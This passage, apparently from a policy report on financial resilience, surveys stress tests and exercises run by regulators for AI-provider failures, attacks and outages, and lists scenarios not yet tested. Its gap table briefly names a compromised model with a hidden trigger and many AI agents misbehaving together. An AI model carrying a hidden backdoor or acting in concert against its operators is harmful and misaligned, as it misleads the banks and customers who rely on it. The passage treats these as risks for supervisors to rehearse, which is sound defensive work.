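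A suspect AI model could produce such effects. Suppose five banks each assess 1,000 loan applications a day with the same faulty model, and three of them stop using it and pause lending. If half of their applicants go to the other two banks, those banks each receive 1,750 applications a day. The faulty model now handles 3,500 applications a day instead of 5,000, so the number of bad decisions has fallen by only 30% even though 60% of the banks have stopped using the model.

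SIMEX26 took place in the same month as the Google Cloud outage in London, and its findings are not yet public. The Bank launched a linked stress test, CORST26, in April 2026. Firms are examining the effects of disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. (CORST, the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, is the new name for the cyber stress tests.)

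A cloud failure would also stop any AI model running in the affected data centres, so both exercises could reveal something about dependence on AI. But the published descriptions mention only cloud and third-party disruption, so the scenario may still be a clean outage. The Bank invites systemic firms to CORST in rotation and participation is voluntary, so the results describe the participants and may overstate the resilience of the rest of the sector. The Bank also plans to invite institutions it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers, so an AI provider could take part.

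### Shared suppliers and cross-border exercises

In one Asia-Pacific exercise, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rehearsed a cloud crisis with eight financial authorities, including those of Singapore, Australia, Japan and Indonesia, according to Finextra's *APAC regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise*. Because the suppliers took part, the authorities could find out what each supplier would tell its customers and when, which a facilitator playing the supplier could only guess.

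SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade body, runs a series of exercises called Quantum Dawn. Finextra's *Global banks model doomsday ransomware scenario* describes the 2019 exercise, Quantum Dawn V, which simulated ransomware attacks on a very large American bank and then on similar banks in Asia and the UK. Securities firms, banks, asset managers and market infrastructure companies from several continents practised coordinating their responses. Quantum Dawn VII, in November 2023, simulated an outage at a critical outside supplier, which is closer to the failure of a shared AI provider.

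On 18 May 2026, the G7's group of cyber experts simulated a large cyberattack across all seven countries. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) reports that the exercise tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and that the group will hold such exercises more often. The announcement calls the exercise a success but lists no weaknesses, so other sectors can learn little from it. In October, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on cyberattacks that use frontier AI (the most advanced models) (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026).

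A simulated financial default is partly comparable to an AI provider's insolvency. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, rehearsed the default of a hypothetical member they all shared. The Bank of England published its findings in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). Many organisations had to react to one failure at once, as an AI provider's customers would. But a clearing house can sell the failed member's trades to other firms, whereas a hospital can't buy a replacement for a closed model.

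### AI as the target of an attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came closer to testing the failure of an AI system. In June 2024 it held a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They worked through a security incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it. A second exercise, held that September at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco, dealt with an AI security incident in the financial sector.

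CISA used both exercises to develop its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies should report about an attack or a weakness in an AI system, and how CISA will share it. Reporting is voluntary. A bank that suspected poisoning could use the playbook to warn others before it had proof.

These exercises involved an AI system that attackers had damaged, so they are relevant to compromised models. They are less useful for the routing and compiler faults of 2025, which involved no attacker and which customers might never have classed as security incidents.

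### Outside finance

Most published exercises on shared dependencies come from finance, where supervisors can bring competing firms together. In health, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA ran Cyber Europe 2022 with more than 800 experts. They faced manipulated laboratory results and attacks on hospital networks on the first day, and a threat to release patients' medical data on the second. The scenario did not involve a failing AI model, but manipulated results resemble the bad-data problem in AI diagnosis because a doctor may act on a false figure even when every computer is working.

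A simulation by the Defence, Security and Resilience Lab in November 2026 tested wider dependencies. The simulated attack was on cables and satellites, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis* quotes Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, saying many plans made in isolation "fell apart when put into practice" during the exercise.

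Rathi added that some firms couldn't be confident their essential services would survive a severe disruption, partly because they relied on suppliers they had not properly tested. This supports the case for exercising several plans together, but it is one official's account, from a speech urging firms to prepare more.

### The British dispute over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI-related incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach. Witnesses had told the committee about reliance on a few American technology companies and about trading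 systems that might all react alike.

The Bank rejected that description on 1 April. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was already analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, studying herding among trading agents, and working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. She argued that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, although the risk could grow quickly.

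The committee noted that about three-quarters of British financial firms use AI in core functions, but that figure is weak evidence of how many would be in trouble if one language model failed. Still, none of the work described in Breeden's letter was a completed sector-wide test of an AI service failing. The committee also asked for tests of "AI-driven market shocks", but these are only one problem a broken model could cause. A market test would not show how a bank copes when its provider withdraws a model.

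By then, CMORG had published two severe but plausible AI scenarios for firms to use in their own tests. Breeden's letter describes both as cyber scenarios based on attackers' use of new AI technologies, so neither is about a bank's own model failing. CMORG's later guidance on frontier AI also deals mainly with faster attacks and repairs, though it recommends designing AI agents to "fail safely" (FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*).

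The Bank could also choose AI for its next system-wide exploratory scenario. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed sources who said that AI was one of several options and that the Bank had not decided. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That might help someone designing an insolvency exercise estimate when investors would stop funding an AI provider, but the scenario assumes that the AI models keep working.

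In November the Bank announced firmer plans. Its 2027 CORST will include a frontier-AI scenario, and it scheduled a December 2026 exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. Business Quarter says the December exercise is about cybersecurity incidents, so AI is probably the attacker's tool. The 2027 test also seems to be mainly about attacks, but Business Quarter adds that it will examine "AI-related operational disruption", which could include a failing model. The Bank has not published the scenario, so it could still add a model failure.

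Regulators have a reason to start with cyberattacks, because 88% of firms responding to research by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. An exercise about such attacks would test how fast firms can repair weaknesses, contain an intruder and restore their systems, but not whether a lender notices that its model has started rejecting applicants with two jobs.

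Australia's financial regulator, APRA, will run its first stress tests of AI-related risks in 2027, according to UA.News' *Australia's APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests*. The tests cover crises that could arise from AI in general, although APRA has warned most clearly about cyberattacks. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across many firms or "shared technology dependencies" (Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). A widely used AI model would be such a dependency, although the warning was mainly about cyber risk.

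| Exercise or scenario | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| Bank of England cyber stress tests, 2022 and 2024 | None in the published descriptions |
| CISA exercises, 2024 | The target of an attack |
| CMORG's two AI scenarios, 2025 | Attacker's tool |
| G7 exercise, May 2026 | None in the published description |
| SIMEX26 and CORST26 | None stated, though models on the affected cloud would stop |
| G7 tabletop exercises approved in October 2026 | Attacker's tool |
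| UK authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Probably attacker's tool |
| CORST, 2027 | Mainly attacker's tool; possibly also a failing service |
| APRA stress tests, 2027 | Not yet specified |

### Who oversees the suppliers

The Treasury Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee them.

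The Treasury announced its first four designated companies in July, and oversight began on 13 July. They are the regional or British companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Financial Regulators to Oversee Critical Third Parties* (2026). No company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list. Breeden had said in April that the Treasury could designate an AI provider whose failure would threaten financial stability.

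The distinction is less clear in practice, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and sell other companies' models through their clouds. A bank that uses Claude through AWS has a designated company in its supply chain, while one that buys access directly from Anthropic may not. But designating AWS doesn't give regulators the same powers over Anthropic, which decides when to update or retire Claude.

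Under the regulators' rules, a designated company must regularly test whether it could keep disruption to its most important financial-sector services within a maximum tolerable level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also rehearse its incident plan with a representative group of the financial firms it serves. These exercises could produce better evidence than a bank's own, because the designated company can see its servers and its other customers.

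How much such a test reveals about AI depends on how the company measures disruption. If it counts only minutes of downtime, a model that answers every request but makes twice as many errors than usual would pass. Limiting the error rate on a fixed set of questions would catch that, but the supplier and the regulators would have to agree on the questions and keep them secret. If another company developed the model, the cloud provider might be able to detect the fault but not repair it.

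The Bank of England drew a different lesson from the autumn's failures in its November *Financial Stability Report*. It said the Microsoft and Google outages showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. A second provider helps during an outage, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that its model may repeat many of the first model's mistakes.

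### Scenarios without a published test

Authorities and firms may have run exercises that they never made public, so the gaps below are gaps in the published record.

| Scenario | Closest published exercise | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | Bank of England, 2022: corrupted payment data | Whether anyone notices worse answers from a shared model |
| Faulty update | None that starts with a supplier's update | Acceptance tests, rollback and the review of past decisions |
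| Compromised model | CISA, 2024 | Finding a hidden trigger and agreeing when to stop using the model |
| Withdrawn access | None | A legal order, short notice and backups under the same government |
| Insolvency | Clearing houses, 2025: default of a shared member | The loss of a service that customers can't copy |
| Rationed capacity | Cloud exercises | Partial service, retries and whose requests go first |
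| Many agents misbehaving together | None with real firms; researchers have planned or run simulations | Who can stop the agents, and how fast |
| AI failure during another crisis | Defence, Security and Resilience Lab, 2026: cables and satellites | The loss of a model together with its fallback |

Withdrawn access would be the easiest of these scenarios to test, because participants need little more than a legal notice and a list of their suppliers. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, it is also one of the harder scenarios to dismiss as implausible. The exercise would need people who seldom attend outage tests, such as export lawyers and officials who deal with foreign governments.

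Silent degradation would take more work to test, but the Bank's stress tests already collect data from many firms at once. The Bank could give ten banks outputs from the same stand-in model and ask each to check 120 of them, without saying whether the model had changed. As in the earlier sampling example, the banks would probably detect a doubled error rate only by pooling their checks. The exercise would show whether they were willing to share the errors they found, and how long it took them to get legal approval.
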